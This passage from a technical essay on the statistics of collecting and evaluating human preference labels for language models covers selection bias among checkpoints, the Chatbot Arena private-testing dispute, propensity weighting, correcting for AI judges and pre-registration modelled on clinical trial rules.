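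| Equally good checkpoints | Average win rate of the apparent best | Chance that it looks significantly better than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 50.9% | 5% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 12% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 22% |
| 50 | 53.6% | 72% |

This happens under uniform sampling, so it is separate from the bias that adaptive allocation causes. The table assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent. If the checkpoints all answer the same prompts, they share some of the error and the overestimate is smaller.

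Choosing the winner is still sensible, because checkpoints usually differ. If their true win rates have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same as the noise, the apparent best of ten will look about 3.4 points better than average, twice its true advantage of about 1.7 points.

A confirmation set corrects the estimate. The team freezes the winner and compares it with the reference on prompts that played no part in any earlier decision. The luck that made the checkpoint win doesn't carry over to these labels. However many candidates the team started with, a checkpoint that is no better than the reference will win 50% of these comparisons on average and has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If the team collects 1,000 confirmation labels on top of the original 10,000, those 1,000 give an interval of about ±3 points.

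Reusing the old test set can't do this. If the team reanalyses the labels that picked the winner, it will find 52.4% again. Collecting new labels on the old prompts removes the luck in the annotators' choices but not the luck in the prompts, which may happen to suit the winner. The problem grows over several rounds, because keeping the best-scoring version each time fits the model a little more closely to that test set, even if nobody trains on it.

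There are ways to reuse a test set safely, but they make real improvements harder to detect. Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe earlier methods that reveal only rounded results and correct for every modification the developer might have tried. Suppose a team learns only "pass" or "fail" and designs each version in response. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 31 over five tests. Dividing a 5% significance level equally among them gives each a threshold of about 0.16%. Feng and colleagues consider this too strict when most modifications are improvements or resemble one another, and they look for more powerful corrections.

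The same problem arises if the winner fails its confirmation test and the team then tries the runner-up on the same set, because the team is picking a winner again. It needs either another fresh set for the runner-up or a plan, made before the first test, to test both and divide the 5% between them.

### The dispute over private testing on Arena

This problem led to a public argument about Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of the site's comparisons and found that some developers could test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the period before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

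As an experiment, they also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. On the Elo scale that Arena uses, a 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52.4% of direct comparisons. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, submitting more variants raised the best score considerably, although the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for twenty in another.

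In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena replied that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It said the identical model's two scores were within their margins of error. It also rejected the simulation, which drew scores from a bell curve whose spread the researchers had chosen. Arena calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points to the score. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it separates random error from real differences between variants and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

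Arena's estimate of the random part looks about right. With 3,000 votes per variant, a rough calculation like the one for the ten checkpoints gives about 14 points for the best of 50. But the figure depends heavily on the number of votes, and would be about 25 points with 1,000 votes each. The experiment's point also holds even though the two margins of error overlap, because ordinary noise was enough to move a model past four competitors, and a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

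Arena also says that the bias fades as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. If the published score pools old and new votes, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes would shrink to about 6.6 points after 2,000 more. A score based only on the fresh votes would not have this bias, because those votes would serve as a confirmation set.

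A variant may be better at pleasing Arena's voters without being better for anyone else, and fresh votes from the same site would still confirm its lead. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to a set number of private variants, perhaps three at a time. Publishing every score would at least let readers see how many variants a developer tested before picking the winner. A team that tests 27 checkpoints internally should also report that number beside its result.

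### Decisions between rounds

Most decisions between rounds don't need any of these corrections. A team that continues training from the wrong checkpoint or labels the wrong mix of prompts will usually find out in the next round and can change course with little loss.

Requiring statistical significance for such choices can do harm. Suppose a new version has a true win rate of 51% against the old one. With 1,000 labels, it has only a 9% chance of passing a standard significance test, so a team that requires a pass will usually discard the improvement. A team that takes whichever version is ahead will choose correctly 74% of the time. Improvements of this size matter because they can add up over many versions, as Meta's did.

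However, the team can't report the sum of the measured gains from these choices as progress. If all the versions were equally good, those that came out ahead by chance would lead by an average of 1.3 points. After adopting five of them, the team would count more than six points of improvement that didn't exist. To measure progress, it should compare the latest version directly with the first, on fresh prompts.

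Collecting more labels for training is an ordinary engineering choice. But a team that collects more because a result is almost significant, and plans to test it again, needs error control.

How much evidence a team needs before releasing a candidate depends on how easily it can withdraw the release. If a chat product can return to the old model within an hour, a small release to real users is a sensible next step and a better test than more offline comparisons, as Meta found with version 12. Published weights can't be recalled, and a public claim that a model beats a competitor is hard to take back. For these, the team should use a confirmation set and a threshold it fixed beforehand. The team should check for harm often and pause even on weak evidence, because a false alarm causes only a short delay while a missed problem may hurt people.

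Ending the programme is harder to reverse than it seems, because trained annotators move on and vendors can't replace them quickly. The error to guard against is stopping while the policy is still improving. If each round adds one point, a comparison of 1,000 labels will show no lead 26% of the time, so one flat round is weak evidence that improvement has stopped. Comparing the newest policy with the one from three rounds earlier, where the expected gap is about three points, reduces that chance to about 3%.

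The team should also decide how large a gain would justify another round. Suppose that gain is two points, or a 52% win rate against the earlier policy. If the newest policy wins 49.8% of 1,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval extends to 52.9%, so a two-point gain is still plausible. With the same win rate over 5,000 comparisons, the upper limit is 51.2%, and the team can reasonably stop.

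## Valid inference after adaptive collection

An allocation rule directs labels toward its objective and may leave other arms with few. When collection ends, the team may still want to know how good those arms are, or how the model performs on ordinary traffic. If the team recorded the propensities, it can often correct its estimates, but valid confidence intervals require more care.

### Weighting by the propensity

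In the earlier three-label example, two checkpoints with true win rates of 50% got one label each, and the third label always went to the leader. A trailing checkpoint had no chance of getting it, so no formula could correct the result. A correction becomes possible if the team instead gives the third label to the leader with probability 0.8 and to the other checkpoint with probability 0.2, tossing a coin if they are level. Each checkpoint's plain average is still too low, with an expected value of 46.25%.

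Inverse propensity weighting divides each label by the probability of collecting it. For checkpoint A, the third label counts as

$$\hat\Gamma=\frac{\mathbb{1}\{\text{A gets the label}\}}{e}\,Y$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $e$ is A's propensity, and the indicator is 1 if A gets the label and 0 if B does. When A is behind, it gets the label one time in five and a win counts as 5, so the expected value is 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5. When A is ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.5. The propensity cancels regardless of the first two labels, so the weighted label is unbiased for A, and by symmetry for B.

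| A after two labels | Chance | A's propensity | Value of a win | Variance of the weighted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 1/4 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| Level | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Behind | 1/4 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.25 |

With more labels, the team adds up the weighted values and divides by the total number of labels, $T$. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that dividing by $T$ removes the bias. An ordinary average divides by the number of labels the arm received, which depends on its early luck, whereas $T$ is fixed in advance. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes the method as standard for adaptive designs.

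Weighting adds variance. The weighted third label's variance averages about 1.03 over the table, compared with 0.75 if the team had always tossed a coin. With so few labels, the correction makes the estimate less accurate. Averaging A's first label with its weighted third label gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.32, while the plain average is biased but has a mean squared error of 0.19. Weighting becomes worthwhile when there are enough labels for the bias to matter more than the noise.

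Much of the extra variance is avoidable. The augmented version starts from a prediction $\hat m$ of the arm's win rate, based only on earlier labels, and applies the weight to the error in that prediction:

$$\hat\Gamma^{\text{aug}}=\hat m+\frac{\mathbb{1}\{\text{A gets the label}\}}{e}\,(Y-\hat m)$$

Predicting 50% in the example lowers the variance from 1.03 to 0.64. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but not biased, because the weighted error corrects for the prediction's mistakes on average. In simulations for *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025), both versions gave reliable intervals, and the augmented version's intervals were substantially shorter.

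### Why ordinary intervals can still fail

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This interval is correct if the estimate would be normally distributed over many repetitions, but an unbiased estimate may not be.

Hadad and colleagues demonstrate this with two equally good arms. Their rule splits the first half of the observations evenly and gives the leader 90% of the second half. With 1,000 preference labels, the standard error of a checkpoint's weighted second-half average would be 2.4 percentage points if the checkpoint was ahead at halfway and 7.1 points if it was behind. Over many repetitions, the estimates therefore come from a mix of a narrow distribution and a wide one, and the low estimates are more spread out than the high ones.

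Collecting more labels doesn't fix this. Hadad and colleagues still found the distorted shape with a million observations, because when two arms are equally good, chance determines which one leads at halfway, however long the first half is. A sampling floor doesn't fix it either, since the distortion appeared here even though neither arm's propensity fell below 10%. The problem fades if one arm is clearly better, because nearly every repetition then has the same leader.

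Ordinary unweighted estimates have the same weakness. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) proved in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that the distribution of these estimates doesn't approach a normal curve as the sample grows under standard bandit algorithms when the best arms are tied. This is a problem for feedback teams, which mostly want confidence intervals for checkpoints that are close in quality.

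### Two repairs

Hadad and colleagues' solution is to give each augmented label a second weight, $h_t$, which shrinks when the propensity is small:

$$\hat Q=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat\Gamma_t^{\text{aug}}}{\sum_t h_t}$$

In the simplest version, $h_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$. A label's variance is proportional to $1/e_t$, and multiplying the label by $\sqrt{e_t}$ cancels that. Every label then contributes the same variance to the numerator, whose spread no longer depends on which arm happened to lead early. In the 1,000-label example, the standard error of the estimate is 1.9 points for a checkpoint that led at halfway and 3.1 for one that trailed, compared with 2.0 and 3.9 without the second weight. The standard errors still differ, but if each team divides the error in its estimate by the standard error from its own run, the result follows a normal curve in large samples.

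They tested this on three arms with a form of Thompson sampling. Intervals around ordinary averages contained the true value far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly so. The augmented estimates without the second weight were unbiased but very noisy. The adaptively weighted intervals had roughly the right coverage, even for a bad arm that got only about 50 of 100,000 observations. But ordinary averages often had the smaller mean squared error, especially when the arms differed a lot, so a team that only wants a best guess may reasonably use them.

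The method needs known propensities that don't shrink too quickly, and an analysis date fixed in advance. It also assumes that every observation comes from one unchanging population, which drift would violate.

Zhang and colleagues' method suits collection in rounds better. The team calculates the difference between two arms within each round and divides it by that round's standard error. The split was fixed before the round began, so in a large round this ratio follows a standard normal curve whatever happened in earlier rounds. The team then adds the ratios and divides the sum by the square root of the number of rounds.

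For example, checkpoint A leads B by 5 points in a round with 500 labels each, then by 4 points in a round with 800 labels for A and 200 for B. The standard errors are about 3.2 and 4.0 points, and dividing each lead by its standard error gives 1.58 and 1.01. The sum of these two values divided by √2 is 1.83, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The method compares arms only within rounds, so it tolerates drift that affects both equally. But each round has to be large, with a reasonable number of labels for each arm. A round split 990 to 10 has a standard error of about 16 points, so a true 5-point lead adds only 0.3 to the sum, while the round adds as much noise as any other. The method is probably the best default for comparing two frozen models over a few rounds. Adaptive weighting is more useful for estimating a single arm's win rate, or when the propensities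 change with every label.

*Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) simulates the experiment 200 times under each of many candidate values and keeps the values that fit the observed data. The resulting intervals were up to 50% narrower for undersampled arms at similar coverage, but a team can use the method only if its allocation rule is written as a program. Confidence sequences work even when the allocation rule has no randomness, but their intervals are wider.

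### Adding AI judges

A language model can judge thousands of comparisons for the price of a few human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting choice between a noisy estimate from a small set of human labels and a biased one from a large set of AI labels. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help, because different models often make highly correlated errors (*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, 2026).

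Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure the AI judge's error and then subtracts it. Suppose the judge picks a new model in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People label a random 500 of them and pick the new model in 52%, while the judge picks it in 58% of the same 500. The judge overstates the win rate by 6 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 54%. Using the human labels for those 500 comparisons and the judge's labels for the rest would give 59.7%, because the AI labels far outnumber the human ones.

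Using the judge at full strength can make the estimate worse. If it agrees with people on 68% of comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, against 2.2 for the human labels alone. The usual remedy is a tuning weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat p=\bar Y_{\text{human}}+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{human}}\right)$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's average over all the comparisons and $\bar f_{\text{human}}$ is its average over the ones people labelled. The best value in the example is about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 52.7% with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the judge has added little.

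The agreement figure is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human labels in a set of about 55,000 model comparisons. If wins are evenly balanced, that corresponds to a squared correlation of about 0.13, and GPT-5.2's verdicts help at most as much as 16% more human labels would. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests that a judge is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and is too poor below 0.2.

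Human disagreement limits how well even an excellent judge can predict individual labels. If people split 70:30 on every pair, a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with 70% of individual labels, for a squared correlation of 0.16. Judges that report probabilities can do better when some pairs are much more lopsided than others. Judges should also help more when each label is an average of several people's ratings, which is less noisy than a single vote.

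Skipping the correction is risky even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false positive from raw judge scores peaked at "almost perfect" agreement for many of the usual numeric measures. A judge that favours one model by only 2 points will still produce a highly significant result over 10,000 comparisons, where the standard error is half a point. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to apply a correction, but a preference study will usually need hundreds.

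*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts AI ratings as a substitute in low-stakes work with clearly defined criteria. For safety assessment and mental health, it keeps expert ratings as the standard.

Developers can use the same correction in training. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculate the DPO loss on AI labels, then subtract an estimate of its error, which they make using pairs that people also labelled. They trace the idea to survey sampling in the 1970s. In their experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, it worked better than mixing human and AI labels. Claims about the trained model still need their own human comparisons, even when the training loss is better.

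### Prediction-Powered Ranking

Standard prediction-powered methods assume that people label a random sample, which isn't true when an allocation rule chooses the comparisons. Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, combines the judge correction with inverse propensity weighting. It finds the model scores $\theta$ that solve

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a\lambda_a\,g(\tilde x_i,a,f_a;\theta)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\pi_t(a_t)}\Big[g(x_t,a_t,y_t;\theta)-\lambda_{a_t}\,g(x_t,a_t,f_{a_t};\theta)\Big]=0$$

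Each $a$ is a pair of models, $\pi_t(a_t)$ is the propensity of the pair chosen at step $t$, $y_t$ is the human label and $f_a$ is the judge's prediction. For Bradley–Terry scores, $g$ is the gap between a label and the fitted probability, applied to the two models' scores. The first sum uses the judge's predictions for every pair on $N$ prompts without human labels. The second uses the $T$ human labels to correct the judge, giving more weight to pairs with low propensity. Setting every $\lambda_a$ to zero leaves a weighted fit to human labels alone.

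The weights make every pair count equally in the target, no matter how often the rule sampled it. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, the unweighted fit ranked A first if C–A got a tenth as many labels as the other pairs. With the weights, all three tie regardless of how the labels were allocated.

The intervals rest on several assumptions:

- Every pair keeps a propensity above some fixed minimum.
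- The propensities settle down over time.
- Given the recorded history and prompt, the choice of pair doesn't depend on how people would vote.
- No model wins every comparison with another.
- Prompts and preferences come from the same distribution throughout, so there is no drift.

Sargent and colleagues tested the method on real responses from ten language models to about 64,000 prompts, with scores from ten AI judges averaged into one. The dataset had no human comparisons, so they used a reward model to simulate human votes. Each vote went to the response with the higher reward score, or was a tie if the scores were close. Each trial had 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 prompts with only the AI judges' ratings.

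The "greedy" rule gave 90% of votes to pairs among the five models currently ahead and 10% to pairs drawn at random from all 45. A pair with at least one model outside the top five then gets about 22 of 10,000 votes, each with a weight of 450, while a pair within the top five gets about 920, each with a weight of 11. For each method, the table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true score difference for the pair with the worst coverage.

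| Sampling rule | Simulated votes, unweighted | Simulated votes, weighted | Standard prediction-powered method | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Favours pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

Intervals based on the judge alone scored 0% under every rule. The unweighted methods did well only under Arena's 2024 rule, which samples the pairs almost evenly. The standard prediction-powered method probably failed so badly under the other rules because it measured the judge's error mostly on a few heavily sampled pairs and then used that estimate to correct all of them.

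Of the two methods that stayed close to 90%, PP-Rank was more precise. Under the greedy rule, its mean squared error was 36% lower than that of weighted votes alone, and its intervals were 19% narrower. It recovered the exact order of all ten models in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for weighted votes alone.

A separate experiment measured how often the analysis could certify the best of ten models, meaning that its intervals ruled out the other nine. With uniform sampling and no judge, it succeeded in 38% of 200 trials. A targeted rule, which gave 90% of the votes to pairs that included a possible winner, raised this to 52%. Adding the judge raised it to 74%. Adaptive collection can therefore improve a measurement if the sampling rule is designed for the question the team wants to answer and the analysis accounts for the rule.

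The judges may help less with real people. The simulated voter always gave the same answer to the same pair, whereas people often disagree, and no judge can predict that disagreement. The 36% reduction in error is equivalent to collecting about 56% more votes, but on pairs that split people 70:30, even a judge that always sided with the majority would be equivalent to at most 19% more votes. The case for weighting is stronger, because it follows from the allocation rule and doesn't depend on how well the judge predicts votes.

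#### Why people have to keep voting

Sargent and colleagues also proved a limit on how far AI judges can replace people. Usually, a hundred times as many votes make an estimator's error ten times smaller. If the chance of asking people about some pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can improve at that rate, even with help from a fixed AI judge. ("Well-behaved" means roughly that tiny changes in people's preferences don't make the estimator erratic.)

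For instance, if a pair's propensity falls as $1/\sqrt t$, it gets about 200 of the first 10,000 votes and 2,000 of the first million. The standard error of its win rate then falls from 3.5 points to 1.1, whereas with a constant propensity of 2% it would fall to 0.35. The estimate therefore improves much more slowly than one would expect from the total number of votes. The only exception in the paper is a judge that reproduces every individual vote, which is impossible when people shown the same pair choose differently.

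A good judge lets a team use a lower sampling floor. In a simulation with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, a judge that gave the exact probability of each vote cut the platform's costs by 53% with the same precision. A judge of medium quality saved 14%, and an uninformative one saved almost nothing.

### What transfers to reward models

Weighting works well for ten models or twenty categories of prompts, but badly for individual responses, because there are too many possible responses. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole response would have a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

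Researchers therefore weight by the same ratio of probabilities that defines the coverage ratio. This weight is more manageable, but it still reached about 20,000 in the earlier example of 500 slightly likelier words. Xia and colleagues' correction multiplies the ratios for both responses in a pair, which would give about 400 million if both were that large.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) relies less on these ratios by combining them with a model of people's preferences, much as the augmented estimator does. Its estimate of a policy's win rate converges to the true value if either the preference model or the model of how the data arose is correct. In training, the method still caps very large ratios, which keeps the calculation stable but reintroduces some bias.

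For measurement, a team can usually avoid weighting responses. If it wants the win rate of one frozen checkpoint over another, it can generate responses from each checkpoint as usual. Those responses come from the right distribution, so the team only needs to correct for the propensities of the prompts and model pairs. It can assign probabilities to coarse groups, such as coding prompts or pairs with one response from an older model, and sample at random within each group. Roy and colleagues also set probabilities for pairs of models. Their method works in batches and includes a correction for preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

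The same weights can give a confidence interval for a reward model's accuracy in each group and overall, as long as none of the test labels were used to train the model. If the model predicts 70% of 500 fresh labels in a group correctly, the 95% interval is about 66% to 74%. This accuracy applies to the responses tested and may not hold after further optimisation changes them.

Intervals for the reward model's own parameters are much harder to obtain, though theories for them exist. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) assumes a specific model of preferences and derives intervals for learned rewards that allow for differences between annotators. A similar result in *PILAF* (2025) assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward exactly, which cannot hold if the reward model is misspecified.

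A reward model also has too many weights for classical intervals to be reliable with a few thousand comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that training only a reward model's final layer amounts to a logistic regression on the language model's features. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 features, so 5,000 comparisons provide little more than one label per feature, and classical intervals need many more. When developers train the whole network, billions of parameters change, and the features change with them. An interval for any one weight would not be useful to the team anyway, and the team can learn more from the reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons.

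### A random slice for measurement

The simplest alternative is to set aside part of each round for measurement and let the adaptive rule control the rest. The team draws the prompts for this part uniformly from the target population, compares frozen models on them, and analyses the labels with ordinary averages and intervals. With 500 labels set aside, the estimated win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, regardless of how the adaptive rule chose the other 4,500.

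Whether weighting all 5,000 labels would be more precise depends on how unevenly the rule samples prompts. In one example, hard prompts make up 10% of a product's traffic. The team estimates the win rates on hard and ordinary prompts separately, then averages them by their share of traffic. The table shows how many uniformly sampled labels would give the same precision.

| Share of the 5,000 labels on hard prompts | Equivalent number of uniform labels |
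|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 |
| 50% | 3,050 |
| 90% | 620 |
| 98% | 120 |

If the rule splits the labels evenly between hard and ordinary prompts, a team that looks only at a slice of 500 discards most of the available information. Using the slice alone is better only when the rule gives ordinary prompts less than about 8% of the labels.

A 10% uniform slice also sets a sampling floor for the whole round, since every prompt keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. With that floor, even if the adaptive rule sends 98% of the other labels to hard prompts, the full weighted set is about as informative as 670 uniform labels. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) discusses a formal version of this mixture of uniform and adaptive sampling. The mixture gives valid estimates for every arm but often wide intervals, which the paper narrows by adjusting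 for other recorded information.

Once the team has reported its measurement, it can add the random slice's labels to the training data for the next round, as long as it never uses them again to test a model trained on them. The slice then reduces training value only by the difference between a random label and a better-chosen one. In the earlier calculation for typical on-policy pairs, perfect selection saved at most 16% of the labels, so choosing a tenth of the labels at random would reduce the round's training value by at most 1.6%. The loss is larger where active selection works well, as it did on responses from 30 very different models.

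Most teams should keep such a slice even if they record every propensity. The ordinary analysis of the slice doesn't depend on the recorded propensities being right, and a large disagreement between its estimate and the weighted one suggests that one of them is wrong. The slice is less useful for small groups, since a language with 0.5% of the traffic would get only two or three of the 500 labels.

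### When weighting is impossible

If an arm's propensity was zero, the data contain no human labels for it. Suppose the rule never selected medical prompts, which make up 10% of traffic, and the new model won 55% of comparisons on everything else. Its overall win rate could be anywhere from 49.5%, if it loses every medical comparison, to 59.5%, if it wins them all. More labels on other prompts would not narrow that range much. An AI judge can predict the missing comparisons, but the team can't measure the judge's bias on medical prompts without human labels for them. The team can report the range or restrict the claim to non-medical prompts.

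A team can sometimes recover propensities it didn't record. If the allocation rule was a program and the team kept the code and the labels in the order they were collected, it can rerun the program to calculate the probabilities. If the choice depended only on recorded categories, the team can estimate the propensities by comparing how often each category appears in the sample and in the traffic. Xu and colleagues similarly estimate the policy behind a dataset when it is unknown, though an error in that estimate can bias the result.

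Neither approach works in the earlier example, where the researcher oversampled prompts with a hidden trap but didn't mark them. Every coding prompt would get the same weight, so the estimate would stay at about 48% instead of 60%. If the team still has the prompts and someone can recognise the traps, it could mark them afterwards. Otherwise it has to collect new labels. A thousand comparisons on uniformly sampled prompts would give the overall win rate to within about 3 points, if the team still has both checkpoints.

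## Writing the plan before the first round

Recording propensities is one of several things a team has to plan before any labels arrive. Pre-registration means that, before collecting data, the team writes down the whole plan and deposits a dated copy where nobody can quietly change it.

A plan written before the first round can still let the design change, because it fixes the rules for making changes. Suppose a team sets each prompt category's share of next week's labels according to the reward model's error rate in that category. Nobody knows beforehand how many medical prompts annotators will judge in week four, but once week three is over, anyone with the plan and the labels can calculate the number and check that the team followed its rule. A promise to "collect more data where the model is weak" can't be checked this way, because two people could read the same labels and reasonably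 choose different allocations.

### What trial regulators ask for

The FDA expects a trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, to settle four things before the trial starts: how many interim analyses there will be and when, what may change, the exact rule for changing it, and the statistical methods. An exact rule lets investigators calculate the false positive rate and makes it easier to believe that nobody adjusted the trial to help a favoured treatment. According to ICH, if investigators change the sample size in response to the estimated effect and then analyse the data as if they hadn't, the false positive rate can more than double.

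Both bodies allow investigators to depart from planned rules in some circumstances. ICH describes a trial that plans to continue with the more effective of two doses. If the doses work equally well but the higher one raises an unexpected safety concern, a committee should be free to choose the lower one. The plan should therefore list the factors that could justify a departure and use an analysis that stays valid if one occurs.

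Whether departing from the plan does any damage depends on the analysis. Investigators can ignore an advisory futility rule without raising the false positive rate. With a binding rule, they get a slightly easier threshold for success in return for a promise to stop. If they continue anyway, FDA will probably treat the trial as having failed to show that the drug works, even if the final result is positive.

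A feedback team with a confirmation set can break its own rules during training without affecting the error rate of the final test. ICH similarly accepts that protocols for exploratory trials may contain only general principles for adaptation, because a separate trial will usually confirm the findings. Training rounds are also exploratory, so only the final test needs a fully specified plan.

ICH's E20 guideline still appears to be a draft. ICH endorsed the text for consultation in June 2025, and the EU accepted comments until 30 November that year, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*. In 2026 ICH finalised an annex on good clinical practice (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*), and in November it announced that it had adopted a guideline on stability testing (RAPS, *Final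 ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*), but there is no sign that it has adopted E20. Until it does, FDA's 2019 guidance and other regional rules apply. The section on Bayesian methods seems the most likely to change, since ICH marks it as not fully harmonised.

Drug companies and European industry groups praised the draft overall but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a fixed one (Eglovitch, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* also includes requests for more examples and for explicit recognition of platform trials. The companies' objection to the extra paperwork is reasonable, but it is fair to ask a feedback team why it should adapt at all, because random selection did about as well as active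 selection in several of the experiments described earlier.

Under the CONSORT extension for adaptive designs, investigators should describe in the published report the adaptations they planned, the decisions they made, the interim results behind those decisions and the steps they took to keep those results confidential. They should also provide data on whether patients who joined at different stages were similar. A feedback team could provide similar data on whether prompts and annotators were similar across rounds.

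### Simulating the design

For a complicated design, no formula gives the false positive rate or the power. Investigators instead write the whole plan as a program and simulate the trial thousands of times under conditions they choose, including the treatment's true effect. If they set that effect to zero, the false positive rate is the share of runs that end in a declaration of success. The FDA notes that 100,000 runs estimate a rate near 2.5% to within about 0.1 percentage points.

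The hard part is choosing which scenarios to simulate. The FDA gives the example of a drug for a cancer that kills most patients within two years. "No effect" means equal death rates in both groups, but that shared rate could be 75%, 99% or anything else. Experts might rule out rates below 75%, and the investigators could then simulate six values from 75% to 99%. If only half of the placebo patients died, the death rate would fall outside the simulated range, and the investigators would need to run more simulations.

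ICH also wants every simulation study to include a simple benchmark design, so that readers can see what the adaptive design gains. For a feedback team, the natural benchmark is uniform sampling. ICH further requires the study to describe a few individual simulated trials with different outcomes. These descriptions help colleagues who don't think in error rates, because they can follow one simulated programme week by week and notice a decision they would never accept.

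In preference data, a team may easily forget to vary how much annotators differ. Suppose it plans a final test of 4,900 comparisons, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%, and has 100 annotators label 49 comparisons each. That calculation treats every label as independent. But some annotators may consistently favour the new model's style, so each person has a personal win rate for it. If the team wants a conclusion about a wider population than these 100 people, the variation matters a great deal:

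| Standard deviation of annotators' personal win rates | Power, if the analysis allows for the variation | False positive rate, if the analysis ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 5% |
| 3 points | 73% | 7% |
| 5 points | 63% | 11% |
| 10 points | 37% | 25% |

These figures come from a standard formula for clustered data, and a simulation would give about the same answer. Collecting more labels from the same people is an expensive way to restore power. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the team would need about 9,500 comparisons from its 100 annotators to get back to 80% power. Spreading the original 4,900 comparisons over 490 people instead would give about 77%.

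Training is harder to simulate, since nobody can retrain a large model thousands of times. A team can do a few small-scale runs with a reward model in place of the annotators, as Wolf and colleagues did. These runs may reveal a rule that leaves a category with too little data or a policy that collapses in round two, but they can't reliably predict how much the real model will improve.

### Restricting access to interim results

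People who know how a trial is going can change it without meaning to. ICH describes investigators who learn of a disappointing early estimate and take it as proof that the treatment doesn't work. They may then enrol fewer patients and make less effort to keep them in the trial. No statistical method can correct for this afterwards, because nobody knows how behaviour changed.

Regulators therefore want an independent committee to review the interim results and separate statisticians to prepare them. The committee normally tells the sponsor only what to do next, such as continue the trial or drop a dose. FDA adds that the committee's job is to apply the existing plan, not to search the results for things to change. A written data access plan lists who may see the results and when, and the committee keeps minutes.

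A feedback team can't copy this arrangement completely, because the people who train the policy on the labels will inevitably learn which responses annotators prefer. The team can still hide win rates from annotators and their managers. A manager who hears that the new model is losing on personal advice might start coaching annotators on those prompts, which would create drift. The team can also hide the final test's results from everyone until all the labels for that test are in.

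A decision can reveal the results it was based on. Someone who knows the formula for changing a trial's sample size can work backwards from the new size to the estimated effect. ICH suggests coarse rules that allow only a few possible sizes, so that many results lead to the same decision. In feedback collection, annotators who suddenly get many medical prompts may guess that the model is weak in that area and judge it more harshly. Rounding each category's allocation to the nearest 100 labels and mixing the categories in every annotator's queue would make this less likely.

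Some decisions can be made without knowing which arm is ahead. The FDA describes a trial of eliprodil for severe head injury. The investigators were unsure how placebo patients' outcomes would divide among three categories. Partway through, they examined all patients' outcomes together, without using the treatment assignments, and raised the sample size from 400 to 450. Changes of this kind generally have little or no effect on the false positive rate.

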